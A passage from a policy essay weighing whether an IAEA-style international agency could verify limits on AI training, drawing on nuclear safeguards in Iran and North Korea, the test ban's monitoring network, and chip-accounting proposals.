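As for software, Belfield replies that although a trained model may be intangible, training it takes physical resources. By 2030, the largest runs could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. This is a good answer for new frontier models, but it doesn't help once a model exists, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it without limit. Plutonium can't be copied, so the IAEA has never had to account for this.

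The charge of failure rests mainly on Iran and North Korea. Iranian informants, rather than the agency's accounts of nuclear material, revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme. In its May report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA said it was still waiting for credible explanations of undeclared nuclear material at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It judged that the three sites had belonged to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Military attacks hit Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but the IAEA (2025) was still urging Iran to let them into the damaged ones and give them access to its stocks of enriched uranium. Without access to the uranium, the agency cannot keep its accounts up to date.

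North Korea has refused IAEA monitoring since 2002, apart from a period that ended in April 2009. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency reported in 2022 that it had not been able to enter the Yongbyon nuclear site or any other place in the country since then. It followed the programme through satellite images and public information. North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests while the agency had no inspectors there, and the test ban's network detected every one from abroad. A government that expels inspectors stops safeguards from working but doesn't affect seismic stations in other countries.

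Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, adds that the agency can report a violation but cannot punish it. The response is up to the UN Security Council and individual governments. Sanctions brought Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its programme and gave inspectors extensive access. The deal weakened substantially after the United States left in 2018. An AI agency would find enforcement even harder if the violator were the United States or China, since both can veto Security Council action.

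Belfield replies that the IAEA has been remarkably successful by most assessments, and Wasil also values the reliable information its inspectors provide. Wasil suggests judging an AI agreement by the more modest standard of whether it gives researchers enough time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, to learn to build advanced AI safely. By that standard, an agreement could be worth making even if it later breaks down.

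These replies are reasonable on enforcement, because no inspectorate can make great powers act, but they are weaker on detection. The agency could investigate Iran's old sites partly because uranium leaves traces. Inspectors found uranium particles in samples they took at Varamin and Turquzabad many years after the programme ended. A past training run would leave no such traces in a data centre, so an AI agency that missed a violation at the time might never be able to detect it later.

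### Which tool for which task

AI proposals combine tools from several treaties, depending on what inspectors need to do. The last column shows how the test ban handles the same task.

| Task | Tools that AI proposals choose | Main models | In the test ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Register, serial numbers, tracking from the factory, approval of transfers | IAEA safeguards, START I | Nothing to count |
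| Find undeclared sites | Sales records, satellite images, intelligence, whistleblowers, inspections | Arms control, Additional Protocol | International Monitoring System |
| Check use | Resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, logs, repeated computations | IAEA safeguards, START I, new methods | No permitted explosions to tell apart |
| Respond to an alarm | Questions to the suspected state, then a challenge inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention | Questions, then an inspection if 30 Council members agree |

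The proposals sometimes depart from their models. In the MIRI draft, for instance, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself.

These designs rely much more on accounting than on remote detection because accounting does not need a signal from the forbidden activity. The test ban's monitors don't need to know where a country keeps its plutonium, because an explosion will shake the ground wherever it happens. A banned training run on a few hundred chips produces nothing that outsiders could distinguish from ordinary business. But if inspectors know where every chip should be, a missing chip is evidence that something is wrong, and they can act on it before anyone starts training.

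The method depends on a complete list at the start, since an unregistered chip can't be reported missing. New chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could record them as they are made. Existing chips are scattered around the world, and some have been sold illegally. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even if the lower figure is right, about one in 300 of those chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at the slower of the two rates.
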